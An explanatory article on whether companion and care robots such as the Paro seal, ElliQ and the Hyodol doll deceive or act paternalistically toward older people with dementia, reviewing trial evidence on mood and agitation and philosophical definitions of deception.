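# Deception and paternalism by care and companion robots for older people and people with dementia

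## Which robots are meant, and who lives with them

Companion robots keep older people company, and care robots help them with tasks such as reminding, monitoring, fetching or lifting. Some machines do both. Many of these older people live alone or have dementia. Families, care homes and governments buy the robots in the hope of making people calmer and happier. Some of that comfort may depend on the person falsely believing, for instance, that the machine is alive or fond of them. Some robots also press people, for their own good, to do things they would rather not do. Most of the debate about these robots concerns these two worries, deception and paternalism.

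A woman in her eighties with dementia sits in a care home with a white robotic seal on her lap. She strokes its fur and talks to it. The seal moves its flippers, opens and closes its eyes and cries like a seal pup, and after about 15 minutes someone collects it. A visitor watching her might not be able to tell whether she takes the seal for an animal or knows it is a machine and enjoys it anyway. Thousands of sessions like this took place in Queensland, Australia, in 2014 and 2015, when Moyle, Jones and colleagues (*Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, 2017) compared the seal, called Paro, with a plush toy and with usual care.

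Nyholm (2023), in *Social Robots and Society*, defines a robot in the usual way, as a machine with a body that senses its surroundings and responds with moving parts to perform some task. A robot vacuum cleaner fits that definition. A social robot is designed to interact with people through social cues such as voice, gaze, touch or movement, and Nyholm's standard example is Paro. Designers of social robots deliberately use anthropomorphism, the very old habit of attributing human or animal thoughts and feelings to things. A child does this when she calls her teddy bear sad, and adults do it when they see faces in random patterns.

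### Robotic pets

Researchers study Paro, a robotic seal, with people with dementia more often than any other robotic pet. Takanori Shibata of AIST, a Japanese national research institute, began developing animal-shaped robots for therapy in 1993, and the eighth generation of Paro went on sale in Japan in 2005, according to AIST's *PARO Robots* (2019). The robot is 57 centimetres long and weighs 2.7 kilograms, roughly as much as a newborn baby. A heater keeps its body warm, and its voice comes from recordings of harp seal pups, according to the online catalogue Robots Guide.

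Paro has sensors for touch, light, posture, sound and temperature under its fur. According to the reseller PARO Robots, the touch sensors let the seal respond well to stroking and badly to hitting. The light sensor detects someone walking past, the posture sensors distinguish being hugged from lying on its back, and the seal can respond to a greeting or a name. The company says the software also adapts over time to how a person handles the seal. Paro doesn't speak, so a resident forms her beliefs about it from its look and movements and from what staff tell her.

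Paro is expensive. Its maker set a list price of $6,000 for the American launch in January 2009, according to the Association for Advancing Automation's *PARO Robots U.S. Inc. Brings Hi-Tech Friends to Life*. By September 2013 about 3,000 had been sold, and Danish nursing homes were using some 300 of them, The Japan Times reported in *Paro's therapeutic value improved* (2013). The total must be higher now, since JETRO, Japan's trade organisation, mentions sales in 30 countries in *Meet Japanese Companies with Quality*, and the maker was still marketing the seal to American hospitals in 2026.

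Paro is also the clearest case of a robotic pet with the status of a medical device. The United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, and Paro has been in the middle one, Class II, since 2009, as a "biofeedback" device. Most of those who report this make, sell or promote the seal, and they describe its status differently. AIST writes that the FDA "certified" it, JETRO writes that it is "registered", and SAEM's *PARO Robot-AIST*, the maker's entry for the 2026 meeting of American emergency physicians, calls it a class 2 device. Biofeedback ordinarily means showing patients a signal from their own bodies, such as muscle tension, so that they can learn to control it, so a buyer can infer very little from the label about whether the seal calms a person with dementia. The classification matters for payment, however. AIST reports that Medicare,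 the American public insurer for older people, and private insurers reimburse prescribed therapy with Paro for patients with anxiety, pain, depression or agitation.

Most families who want a robotic pet will look at something cheaper, such as the Joy for All cats and dogs. These cost $160 or $180, according to *Robotic pets can provide comfort to elderly seniors* (2026), an advice column in the newspaper The Signal. They purr or bark when touched, lift their paws, open and close their eyes, and have brushable fur and a simulated heartbeat. The columnist warmly recommends them to a daughter whose mother has just moved into a home that forbids pets, but warns that some people ignore a robotic pet completely.

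Jennie, a robotic Labrador puppy from the Californian company Tombot, should cost around $1,500, between the prices of the other two. WTOP's *Tombot’s ‘Jennie’ puppy steals hearts at CES 2026* (2026) reports that Tom Stevens founded the company after his mother, who had dementia, became lonelier when he had to remove her dog for safety reasons. Jennie stays on the lap and does not walk, so that nobody trips over it. The Next Web's *Tombot raises $7m to bring its robotic dog Jennie to market* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Tombot claimed more than 23,000 pre-orders and waiting-list sign-ups but had yet to ship any dogs, with first deliveries due in the autumn. Signing up requires little commitment, so the figure is evidence of interest, not of use. Tombot is seeking FDA recognition of Jennie as a medical device, which it did not have as of January.

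Sony's robot dog Aibo first went on sale in 1999. It has now sold out and production has stopped, according to ABC News' *Sony's dog robot can't do chores but offers companionship* (2026). Aibo walks, barks, cocks its head and stores its owner's face. Sony repairs dogs that owners give back and passes them on to hospitals and other facilities. The company does not disclose the price or the number sold. LOVOT is a warm, soft-bodied, wide-eyed robot that follows a person's gaze and coos. Researchers at the University of British Columbia invited people with dementia and their relatives to hold one. Abbasian and Ashar report in *Heartstrings and Hardware* that the participants described joy and curiosity, as well as hesitation and doubts about whether the robot suited their culture.

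### Talking companions and care robots

ElliQ, from the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, looks like a small lamp with a swivelling head beside a touch screen. It is designed to speak first, so it lights up and talks when someone enters the room. It also suggests stretching exercises, reminds people to take their medication and connects them with relatives who have permission to call. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Forget Gen Z*, gives the price as a $250 initiation fee and a subscription from $40 a month. Public programmes in New York, Florida and New Jersey give the device to some people for free. The sources offer only rough figures for its use. Entrepreneur's *‘She Makes Me Laugh’* reports "thousands" of users, and Reporter.gr's *Κούκλες AI κάνουν συντροφιά σε ηλικιωμένους στη Νότια Κορέα*, a Greek news report, gives a figure of more than 800 devices in the New York programme.

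One of the owners, Anthony Niemiec, is an 88-year-old widower in Beacon, New York, who has had his ElliQ for about four years. He plays bingo through it with other older people around the country, and sometimes tells it to leave him alone for a while. He plainly knows it is a machine, but he told Quiroz-Gutierrez that although "you feel like a dummy at first talking to this thing," it comes to feel like having somebody living with you.

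The Korean doll Hyodol goes further by playing a grandchild. It is soft, with the look and voice of a seven-year-old, and runs on ChatGPT and scripts that the company's head, Kim Ji-hee, wrote after interviewing older people. In one script, it greets its returning owner with "Grandma, where have you been? I waited for you all day." Without prompting, it asks for a pat on the head or a share of a snack it cannot eat, and it tells its owner that it loves her. Kim told reporters in The Straits Times' *AI dolls bring comfort to lonely seniors in ageing South Korea* that she made the character dependent on its user because people who have worked all their lives for their families suffer when nobody needs them any more.

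Hyodol is also a care robot. It reminds its owner about meals and medication, and if its motion sensors detect no activity, it alerts the emergency services or a welfare centre, as do dolls from the rival firm Wonderful Platform, according to Cooperativa's *Corea del Sur recurre a muñecos IA como asistentes y amigos* (2026). With the owner's consent, recordings about sleep, mood, meals and pain go to a welfare worker. In AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health*, a spokesman for ElliQ's maker says that ElliQ, by contrast, does nothing without the user's permission. He cites a woman who kept complaining of feeling unwell. ElliQ asked whether it could inform her contact person, she went to hospital, and doctors treated her for an infection that had turned into sepsis. A large part of the dispute over paternalism is whether a robot should ask first when someone's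 health is at stake.

Kim's company counts between 14,500 and 15,000 Hyodols in use. By November 2025 public programmes had distributed more than 12,000 and families had bought only about 1,000, at roughly 1.3 million won (about $880) each, according to СЕГА's *В Южна Корея хората над 65 години се справят с депресията*, a Bulgarian newspaper report. Reporter.gr gives the price as 1.6 million won. According to the Bulgarian report, the average user is 82, and younger and more independent people often find the doll noisy or annoying. In December 2024 the company announced that it had registered Hyodol with the FDA as a medical device, according to Ang's *AI care robot doll from Korea eyes US entry in 2025*. Registration puts a product on the agency's list but does not mean that the FDA has approved it or judged that it works.

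Robots that fetch and lift are still rare in private homes. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes one that helps, but calls home robots that are both useful and lifelike "still mostly a pipe dream". So in 2026, home robots provide care largely by reminding and watching people, and the same device often provides company too.

Robotic pets go mostly to people with dementia, often in care homes, who may or may not understand that the pet is a machine. Talking companions go mostly to people who live alone and who, like Niemiec, generally understand that they are talking to a device. The two groups overlap because dementia also affects people who live alone, and someone who understood that her doll was a device when it arrived may not understand this three years later.

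### Dementia, agitation and consent

Dementia is a decline of memory, language and judgment caused by diseases of the brain, such as Alzheimer's disease. It usually gets worse over years, but understanding does not decline evenly. A person may follow a conversation in the morning and mistake her daughter for her sister by the afternoon. This complicates any rule that staff should explain what the robot seal is, because she may understand the explanation on Monday and have forgotten it by Wednesday.

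Moyle and colleagues note that at least half the residents of long-term care homes in Australia, the United States and Britain have dementia, and that more than half of those have behavioural or psychological symptoms. The 415 residents in their trial were fairly typical of the people who are given a Paro. Their average age was about 85, three quarters were women, and their average score on a 30-point test of cognition was between 6 and 9, which is very low.

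Agitation is the most relevant symptom here. It includes restless, distressed or aggressive behaviour, such as pacing, shouting or hitting out, and tends to peak in the afternoon. Observers usually score it. On one common scale, staff rate how often a resident has shown each of 14 behaviours over the previous two weeks, for a total between 14 and 70. Agitation wears out both residents and staff, and care homes often first treat it with psychotropic drugs, which act on mood and behaviour. Moyle and colleagues describe the harms of these drugs as demonstrated and their benefit as inconclusive. About three quarters of the residents in the trial were taking medication, a count that included painkillers as well as antipsychotics, antidepressants and sedatives. In many homes, the realistic alternative to the robotic seal is medication or an afternoon with nothing to do, since live animals carry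 their own risks and need someone to look after them. Defenders of robotic pets have these alternatives in mind.

Who decides whether a resident gets a robot depends on her capacity, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision. A resident may be able to decide whether she wants a toy seal on her lap but not whether a company may keep recordings of her voice. Capacity can also change from hour to hour. When someone lacks capacity for a decision, a relative or another representative usually makes it, but she can still give or withhold assent, a sign of willingness in the moment such as a yes, a nod or an outstretched hand. In the study by Moyle and colleagues, residents with capacity signed a consent form and next of kin signed for the others. The researchers then sought each resident's spoken assent at every session with the seal or the toy.

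Assent is weaker than consent. It shows that a person is willing to hold the robot now, but not what she thinks it is.

### Three accounts of a good life

Trials of these robots record the signs of a person's mood, engagement and agitation that rating scales and coded videos can detect. Whether contentment measured this way amounts to wellbeing, meaning that her life goes well for her, depends on what wellbeing is. Philosophers have three standard answers. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it feels good to the person living it, so a pleasant half-hour with a robot seal counts in full, whatever she believes about the seal. Desire theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. If she wants the company of a living creature, a machine that she mistakes for one does not give her that, however content she looks. Objective-list theorists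 hold that certain things, usually including friendship, knowledge and pleasure, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them.

All three accounts hold that distress makes a life worse, and nobody in this debate defends leaving a frightened woman to shout through the afternoon. One opinion writer in UnHerd, who hates the robot dog more than any other modern gadget, still grants that such a toy can help someone with advanced dementia, though he fears her family will then visit less. The accounts disagree about how far the people around the woman may compromise honesty or her own choice to give her a calmer afternoon, for example if the seal calms her partly because she thinks it is alive, or if someone puts it on her lap when she would have pushed it away.

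## What the trials measured

The Queensland trial is the largest test so far of a robotic pet with people with dementia. Moyle and colleagues randomly assigned whole care homes to treatments, so that residents who shared a lounge got the same treatment. In nine homes, 138 residents spent time with Paro, a robotic seal. In ten homes, 140 residents got the same seal with its robotics disabled, in effect a plush toy. The other nine homes gave 137 residents usual care. A public research council paid for the trial, and Paro's developer lent five seals.

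For ten weeks a research assistant visited each resident in the two seal groups on Monday, Wednesday and Friday afternoons, handed over the seal with a scripted introduction and left for 15 minutes. Residents were left alone with the seal because a nurse or therapist had led the sessions in earlier trials, and nobody could tell whether residents were responding to the robot or to the person who brought it. On average, residents took part in about 26 of the 30 sessions with Paro and about 24 with the switched-off seal.

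### How observers score mood and agitation

Few of these residents could have filled in a questionnaire about their mood, so the researchers relied on observers. The assistants filmed each resident for half an hour at the start of the trial, in weeks 1, 5 and 10, and in week 15, five weeks after the sessions ended. In the seal groups, they filmed the 15 minutes before a session and the 15 minutes of the session. Coders then timed how long each resident showed pleasure, anger, sadness, anxiety or fear, or no particular emotion ("neutral affect"), how long they behaved in an agitated way, and how long they looked at the seal, touched it or talked. The score is the difference between the two quarter-hours, so a resident who paced less during the session than before it counts as calmer.

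Coders who watched the same film almost always agreed. Their agreement score was 0.95, where 1 is perfect, but this shows only that they applied the same rules. They counted a smile as pleasure whether the woman found the seal funny, was being polite to the assistant or believed that someone had brought back a pet she lost forty years earlier. The coding was also not fully blind, because coders could see whether the seal moved. Each assistant worked with only one of the three groups, so one coder's habits could show up as a difference between treatments.

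The other measure was the short form of the Cohen-Mansfield Agitation Inventory, on which staff rate 14 behaviours. It covers mornings and nights that no camera recorded, but it depends on the memory and goodwill of busy staff. Many staff left the form blank or half finished, and the table of changes on this scale covers only 209 of the 415 residents. Where a later rating was missing, the researchers reused the last one they had.

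### What Paro changed and what it did not

The table gives the trial's main results after ten weeks. Each number is an effect size, which is the difference between two groups divided by the typical spread of scores. Moyle and colleagues treat 0.2 as small, 0.6 as medium and 0.8 as large.

| Outcome | Paro against the switched-off seal | Paro against usual care | Switched-off seal against usual care |
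|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | More with Paro (0.61) | Not compared | Not compared |
| Talking | More with Paro (0.29) | Not compared | Not compared |
| Pleasure | No clear difference | More with Paro (0.20) | No clear difference |
| Neutral affect | No clear difference | Less with Paro (0.18) | Less with the toy (0.20) |
| Agitation on film | No clear difference | Less with Paro (0.12) | No clear difference |
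| Agitation rated by staff | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |

People looked at Paro much more than at the toy and talked a little more when they had it. After ten weeks, Paro had no demonstrable advantage over the toy on mood or agitation, and its advantages over usual care were small. Moyle and colleagues conclude that a soft toy may be enough where money is short, and that Paro should be used when staff are busy elsewhere but should not replace them.

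The week-by-week figures show that much of the effect was novelty. In week 1 the residents with Paro showed more pleasure during sessions than those with the toy (effect size 0.59). Their average gain in pleasure fell from 6.15 in week 1 to 2.71 in week 10. The gain with the toy rose at first, from 0.65 in week 1 to 2.97 in week 5, and by then the difference between the groups was small enough to be due to chance. In week 15 the gain in pleasure from Paro was gone.

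The same figures also show a less welcome result that is missing from the paper's abstract. During sessions in weeks 1 and 5, residents with Paro showed more anger than residents in usual care, and in week 5 they also showed more than residents with the toy. The differences were small (0.20 to 0.26) and were no longer statistically clear by week 10. After reviewing the films, the researchers found that a small group of residents probably accounted for the increase and that their anger was not directed at the seal. Sometimes Paro had interrupted what they were doing, or other residents kept handling it. Some became angry when the assistant took it away. The researchers still call this a possible adverse effect. The coding also does not distinguish a resident who resents having the seal put on her lap from one who has grown so fond of it that she gets angry when she has to give it back.

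The two measures of agitation can differ without either being wrong. The films cover a quarter of an hour with the seal, while the staff form covers a fortnight in which the resident had it for 90 minutes at most. Paro might calm people while they hold it but make no difference by the evening. Moyle and colleagues suggest that a seal cannot meet some of the needs that cause agitation, or that staff failed to notice an improvement. Residents also had limited room to improve, since their average score at the start was about 30 on a scale that begins at 14. The missing forms made the comparison imprecise. Staff ratings were about two points better with Paro than with usual care, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, ran from six points better to two points worse.

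### Costs, steps and the residents who responded

The economic analysis that ran alongside the trial found that Paro cost $50.47 more per resident than usual care (presumably in Australian dollars) and the switched-off seal $37.26 more. Dividing these sums by the fall in staff-rated agitation gives $13.01 per point for Paro and slightly less, $12.85, for the switched-off seal. Both look far cheaper per point than group activities or sensory therapies. But neither fall in agitation was statistically distinguishable from zero, so the true cost per point could be much higher, or there may have been no benefit.

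Moyle, Jones and colleagues, in *Effect of a robotic seal on the motor activity and sleep patterns*, had the residents wear sensor armbands for 24 hours at a time to measure agitation without relying on anyone's judgment. Many residents took the armbands off, and only 175 wore them long enough for the daytime analysis and 280 for the night. After ten weeks, the daytime step count had fallen by about 269 more steps with Paro than with usual care (confidence interval 37 to 501). Paro made no difference to sleep.

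The researchers count fewer steps as an improvement because excessive movement is a core part of agitation, and wandering can tire or injure people. But an armband cannot distinguish wandering from a stroll to the garden, and an 85-year-old who walks less may just be getting less exercise. In week 15, long after the sessions had ended, the Paro group was still walking less than the toy group, although the effects on mood had faded. Chance or some difference between the care homes may explain this better than the robot does.

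Another analysis of the trial, by Jones and colleagues, found that residents with milder cognitive impairment and less agitation gained more from Paro, according to the review *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people*. The researchers recommended that homes restrict Paro to residents with low to moderate agitation. If they are right, the most distressed residents respond least. However, the finding comes from the Paro group alone, according to *Psychosocial Health Interventions by Social Robots*, and calmer, more alert people might have taken a greater interest in anything the assistant handed them. Other studies report good results in moderate and severe dementia, and *The benefits of and barriers to using a social robot PARO*, a review of the seal in care settings, calls the evidence on severity inconsistent.

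### Smaller trials, and cheaper robots

The other trials are much smaller. *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* (Kim and Jeon, 2026) reviews 34 reports of randomised trials, and its figures allow a comparison with several of the best-known trials.

Jøranson and colleagues (2015) tested Paro in Norwegian nursing homes and analysed data from 53 residents. Trained nurses led half-hour group sessions twice a week for 12 weeks. At follow-up, agitation had fallen by 5.5 points more than in the control group, but the confidence interval ran from 0.1 to 11.0, so the true difference could be close to zero. Depression had also fallen. They found an effect on quality of life only among residents with severe dementia. These results are better than those from the Queensland trial, which may be partly because trained nurses led the sessions.

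Petersen and colleagues (2017) gave 35 American residents 20 minutes with Paro three times a week for 12 weeks and compared them with 26 others. Reviewers often cite this trial for its large effects on anxiety and depression, but Kim and Jeon could not tell from the paper whether the scores had risen or fallen. Its table subtracts the score before treatment from the score after, and shows rises of 2.5 points for anxiety and 2.81 for depression with Paro, compared with less than one point in the control group. Higher scores mean worse symptoms. The abstract also reports an increase, but the conclusion reports less stress and anxiety. Kim and Jeon assumed that the figures meant improvement, then repeated their calculations without the trial.

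*Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia*, a meta-analysis, summarises a New Zealand trial by Robinson and colleagues (2013), one of the few to measure loneliness. Seventeen people spent an hour with Paro twice a week for 12 weeks, while 17 others did crafts, watched films or played bingo. About half had cognitive impairment. Loneliness and depression fell slightly with Paro, and quality of life did not change. The comparison was demanding because the control group also had activities and company, but a slight fall among 34 people is weak evidence that a robot relieves loneliness.

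The largest effect in dementia care comes from the cheap robotic cats and dogs. *Implementing Affordable Socially Assistive Pet Robots in Care Homes* reports a four-month British trial of Joy for All pets, for which Kim and Jeon calculate an effect size of 1.05 on the Neuropsychiatric Inventory, a scale of symptoms such as delusions, anxiety, apathy and agitation. The analysis included only 63 residents, and the carers who usually supply such ratings could see which homes had the pets. Even so, these results don't suggest that buyers need the $6,000 robotic seal.

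In a Spanish trial by Valentí Soler and colleagues, people at a day centre who used Paro scored worse on quality of life than the control group, and *Psychosocial Health Interventions by Social Robots* also lists negative effects on irritability. Kim and Jeon rate the Spanish trial as having a high risk of bias, which weakens it as evidence for or against the robot.

Whether the robots reduce drug use matters because medication is often the alternative. *Pet-Assisted Therapy for Delirium and Agitation in Hospitalized Patients with Neurocognitive Impairment* reports that doses of pain and behavioural medication fell in the Petersen trial. In the much larger Queensland trial, medication use did not change significantly in any group. *Impacts of Low-cost Robotic Pets for Older Adults and People With Dementia* found only one study of low-cost pets that checked medication records, and in that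 study agitation fell but medication use did not change. *From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care*, in its survey of reviews, reports an earlier meta-analysis that found a significant fall in medication use across several trials. The claim that Paro replaces sedatives is plausible, but the largest trial does not support it.

### What the pooled results show

Two recent meta-analyses seem to contradict each other. In *Intelligent Robot Interventions for People With Dementia*, Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that robots significantly reduced agitation, by 0.36 standard deviations (interval 0.17 to 0.56). They found no significant effect on overall neuropsychiatric symptoms, depression or quality of life. Kim and Jeon found a significant benefit for neuropsychiatric symptoms (0.44, interval 0.03 to 0.84) but no significant benefit for agitation (0.32, interval −0.07 to 0.71).

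The two estimates for agitation, 0.36 and 0.32, are almost the same, and each comes from four trials, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Fan and colleagues assumed that the true effect was the same in every home, which gives a narrow interval. Kim and Jeon allowed the effect to vary between homes and widened the interval because they had so few trials. Their caution seems right, because staff use the robots in such different ways. But their significant result for neuropsychiatric symptoms partly repeats the result for agitation, because they entered agitation or anxiety scores from the Norwegian, Queensland and American trials under both headings. Leaving out any one of five of the six trials made that result non-significant.

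Kim and Jeon judged none of the 34 reports to have a low risk of bias, mainly because nobody can hide from a resident or a nurse whether the seal is a robot. They rated the certainty of the evidence as low for neuropsychiatric symptoms and very low for everything else, on a four-step scale from high to very low. They conclude that the evidence does not yet support routine use. In one passage they wrongly credit the Queensland staff ratings to a trial in Hong Kong, and they give two different lists of the studies at high risk of bias. They also pool trials with autistic children and hospital patients, though all four trials behind their agitation estimate tested Paro with older people.

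Older reviews give similar figures for agitation. *How do “robopets” impact the health and well‐being of residents*, for example, reports 0.32 from the Norwegian and Queensland trials alone. The reviews pool the same few trials, so their figures don't independently confirm one another. Paro probably has a small calming effect on average, perhaps a third of a standard deviation, and a particular home may see no effect. Kim and Jeon think the best candidate for further testing is a session of 20 to 30 minutes, two or three times a week, with trained staff present. But the benefit of such a session may come from the member of staff, which is the difficulty Moyle and colleagues had set out to remove.

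### Who gains from a quiet resident

Agitation scales record behaviour that troubles other people as well as the resident. A woman who shouts because she is in pain scores high, and if a robot seal distracts her, her score falls whether or not the pain has gone. In the armband paper, Moyle and colleagues describe such behaviour as a meaningful response to unmet needs, so a calmer resident may still need something but have stopped signalling it. The scales do not cover boredom, so a resident who sits silently facing a wall all afternoon gets the best possible agitation score. The Neuropsychiatric Inventory counts apathy as a symptom, but it also counts elation as one, and the British trial of robot cats and dogs reported less elation among its improvements.

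Inoue, Kono and colleagues (2026), in *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement*, measured the effect on staff as well as residents. They placed Paro in the common rooms of six Japanese group homes for an hour, either once or three times a week, for a month. Staff rated the severity of each resident's symptoms and how burdensome they found those symptoms. Burden fell by 3.3 points more in the homes that had Paro three times a week, a statistically significant difference. Severity also fell by 2 points more in those homes, but the confidence interval ranged from 4.1 points better to slightly worse.

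Inoue and colleagues call the change in symptoms clinically meaningful and attribute the uncertainty to the pandemic, which ended recruitment at 92 residents, short of the 147 they wanted. They may be right, but every home had the seal, and the groups' average severity scores differed at the start, at 8.5 in the once-a-week homes and 5.4 in the others. The staff who filled in the ratings also knew how often their home had the seal. Paro's developer co-wrote the paper but did not help choose the homes or collect or analyse the data.

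Relief for staff is a legitimate benefit, since exhausted carers give worse care. Inoue and colleagues reasonably suggest that less burdened staff have more patience with residents, though they did not test this. Their trial shows that a robot can make life measurably easier for the people around a resident while its benefit to the resident remains uncertain. *Increasing efficiency and well-being?*, a review of the claim that such devices improve both, found that more of the Paro studies had examined whether problems such as agitation decreased than whether mood or quality of life improved.

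Residents' own accounts would help, but the instruments record these least. Nobody can tell from a film whether a resident trusts the seal or the person who brought it, what the visit means to her, or whether she would rather have had tea with someone. People with mild or moderate dementia can often answer these questions. For residents as impaired as those in Queensland, researchers would have to rely on what relatives know of their tastes and on how they behave when given a real choice, such as between the seal, a person and being left alone.

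### What the switched-off seal can show

The switched-off seal looked and felt much the same as Paro and came with the same kind of visit, so any difference between the two groups must come from Paro's movements, sounds and responses. These features clearly increased attention, and in the first week they also increased pleasure. Any difference between the switched-off seal and usual care comes from having something soft to hold, the visit, or both.

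The trial compared a moving seal with a still one, and none of its outcomes recorded what residents thought the seal was. So although the toy calmed people about as well as Paro, the trial cannot show that nobody needs to believe the seal is alive. Someone with severe dementia may take a still, furry seal for a sleeping animal, so the toy group may have had the illusion too. A resident may also know that Paro is a machine and enjoy watching it move, as people enjoy a clockwork bird.

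The lack of a clear difference also does not show that Paro and the toy were equally effective. In the video recordings, the Paro group's agitation fell by 1.28 points more than the toy group's, but the interval ran from 1.66 points worse to 4.21 points better. The upper end is larger than Paro's advantage over usual care, 3.33 points. The estimates for pleasure also lean towards the robot, since most of Paro's gain over usual care did not appear with the toy. The only other agitation study in the "robopets" review to compare a robot with a toy was a small pilot with a robotic cat and a plush one, and it found no significant effect.

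Other studies suggest that people can enjoy a robotic pet while knowing it is a robot. Medical Xpress (2021) reported better mood and behaviour in a study at Florida Atlantic University, whose researchers told people with mild to moderate dementia that their cats were robots. The participants still named the cats, and each cat wore a collar with its name. A researcher in recreational therapy at the University of Utah suggests that people in care homes, who receive care all day, like having a chance to give it, "even though they know that it's not live". Because the Florida researchers told every participant, their study cannot show whether people who believed the cats were real would have benefited more or less. Participants may also have forgotten between visits that the cats were robots.

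None of the trials described here used a design that would settle whether the comfort people get from Paro, the robot seal, depends on believing it is alive. Such a trial would give everyone the same moving seal, vary at random whether staff explain that it is a machine, and ask residents at each session what they think it is. If people who know that Paro is a robot grow as calm as people who think it is a seal pup, the comfort does not depend on the false belief.

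## When a robot counts as deceiving someone

A resident who strokes Paro because she thinks it is a live seal pup is mistaken, but philosophers disagree about whether anyone has deceived her. Nobody told her the seal was alive, and its maker sells it openly as a robot. The question matters in practice because a care home that thinks it is deceiving nobody has little reason to find out what its residents believe. Someone can also accept that Paro deceives people and still think the deception harmless.

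### Whether deception needs an intention

A British retreat on robot ethics, sponsored by two research councils, produced five principles for robotics. Under one of them, designers should not exploit vulnerable users by making robots deceptive. Collins (2017) objected in *Vulnerable users* that the principle does not define "deceptive" or "vulnerable".

Sorell and Draper (2017), in *Second thoughts about privacy, safety and deception*, also criticise the principles and defend a strict definition of deception, which Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, report as "the intentional creation of false beliefs". On this view, a robot deceives people only if its design misleads them into taking it for a real human or animal. Sorell and Draper conclude that Paro involves no deception, since it can comfort people without anyone intending them to believe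 that it is a real seal. They add that deceiving someone with a robot is wrong only when the aim is to manipulate that person for the deceiver's own ends.

Many philosophers define deception much as Thomas Carson does, roughly as intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs. He also points out that deception has to succeed, so a lie that nobody believes is not deception.

Amanda and Noel Sharkey focus on the person who holds the false belief. They cite Sissela Bok's point, from her book on lying, that someone who passes on false information because she is misinformed or tired has not lied, but her listener may still be deceived. They accept that Paro's makers wanted only to remind people of a pet and relieve their stress, but argue that a resident is deceived if the robot seal's look and behaviour give her the illusion that it is sentient. They support this with examples from animals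 and care homes.

Birds avoid the viceroy butterfly, which they could safely eat, because it has the markings of the inedible monarch. No butterfly planned this, so the example does show that deception can happen without a mind behind it. But the viceroy has those markings because they fool birds, and butterflies with less convincing ones presumably left fewer offspring. The markings' function largely takes the place of the intention involved when one person deceives another. The example therefore supports a more modest claim, that deception requires either an intention to mislead or a feature that exists because it misleads. Camouflage, also offered as an example, fits less well, because a bird that overlooks a dark moth on a sooty tree has no belief about the moth.

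Paro's cries and blinking exist because they make people respond. If they work only on people who think the seal is alive, Paro resembles the viceroy butterfly, which benefits when predators mistake it for a monarch. The comparison fails if they work equally well on people who know Paro is a machine. The trials have not settled which is true.

The therapy dolls are a closer comparison. Some care homes give residents with dementia ordinary baby dolls to hold and talk about. Sharkey and Sharkey cite a 2006 study by James and colleagues, who found that many of these residents came to believe the doll was a real baby. They tried to feed it, and some were ready to give up their own beds so it could sleep well. The manufacturer made the doll as a children's toy and did not intend anyone to mistake it for a real baby.

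However, a carer gave the resident the doll, and a carer who sees her trying to feed it knows what she believes. A carer who puts the doll back in her arms the next morning may not intend the false belief, but is relying on it. The dolls therefore show that a maker's innocence does not settle whether there is deception, but not that deception can happen when nobody around the person is aware of her mistake.

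A definition of deception that ignores intention also needs some limit, because otherwise a dressing gown hanging on a door would count as deceiving a man who mistakes it for a burglar. Sharkey and Sharkey limit theirs by requiring that the illusion come from the robot's appearance and the way people have programmed it to behave.

They also describe a middle position from Andreas Matthias, who argues that makers can foresee a deception without intending it. The makers of a robotic pet may only want to amuse a child, but they should expect the child to take it for a living animal. This test suits care homes best, because it puts the responsibility on whoever is able to notice the deception. Staff who have watched a resident save part of her lunch for a robot seal cannot use the excuse that nobody meant her to think it was hungry.

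### Alive, feeling or fond of her

People can be wrong about a companion robot in at least three ways. A resident may think the robot is alive. She may know it is a machine but think it has feelings. Or she may think it cares about her in particular, which is the usual worry about emotional deception.

These mistakes can occur separately. A woman who takes Paro for a live pup will probably assume it has feelings, as seals do, but she may not think it is fond of her. The owner of a talking doll may charge it every night and still believe it is pleased when she comes home. Sorell and Draper's test is whether people take a robot for a real animal or human, so a robot can pass it even if its owner is wrong about its feelings and affection.

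Makers are more to blame for these other mistakes. Sætra (2020), in *First, They Came for the Old and Demented*, quotes Sony's claim that being with people is what Aibo, its robot dog, "loves best". He also writes that Paro's creators observed real seals and programmed the robot to encourage interaction and a feeling of real connection. Wanting a resident to feel a connection with the seal is close to wanting her to believe that the seal is attached to her. Sharkey and Wood write in *The Paro seal robot* that the seal's behaviour also encourages people to nurture it.

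As Nyholm reports, the philosopher Aimee van Wynsberghe argues that a robot cannot truly return a kindness and only imitates doing so to win acceptance. She concludes that any relationship built on this imitation rests on deception.

People can also overestimate what a robot understands, and this can hurt them even if they know it has no feelings. In Nyholm's example, a care robot is presented as able to look after an older woman's wellbeing, but it gives her bad advice about what to wear. She falls ill, and the company points to the small print, which tells customers to use the robot at their own risk.

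### Knowing it is a machine and responding anyway

Many people respond to a robot as if it were alive even though they know it is not. In Tampere University's *Emotional wellbeing sealed with deception*, a researcher who likes Paro and knows how it works describes being startled when the robot seal suddenly tossed its head, as she would be by any unfamiliar animal.

Sætra distinguishes full deception, in which a person believes the robot is alive, from partial deception, in which the person would say, if asked, that it is a machine but still bonds with it and reacts to it as though it were real. He excludes cases where people project feelings onto a robot as children do with dolls. For him, a robot is deceptive only if the machine itself makes people treat it as something with a will of its own.

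The term "partial deception" uses the word "deception" too broadly. In an experiment Sætra cites, people put three times as much money into a shared coffee fund when a poster of a pair of eyes hung nearby. Presumably none of them thought the poster could see them, so the eyes changed their behaviour without giving them a false belief. Paro's head toss may have startled the researcher in the same way. If this is deception, then almost everyone who enjoys a social robot is deceived, and the word no longer distinguishes the resident who thinks the seal needs feeding. Sætra accepts the related conclusion that anyone who thinks deception is never justified must oppose all social robots.

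In *The march of the robot dogs* (2002), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that people benefit significantly from a robotic pet only if they systematically delude themselves about their relationship with it. He allows that they may do this unconsciously, which makes his claim hard to test. If a woman says that she knows her cat is a robot, enjoys it and feels better, a defender of Sparrow can reply that some part of her must believe otherwise.

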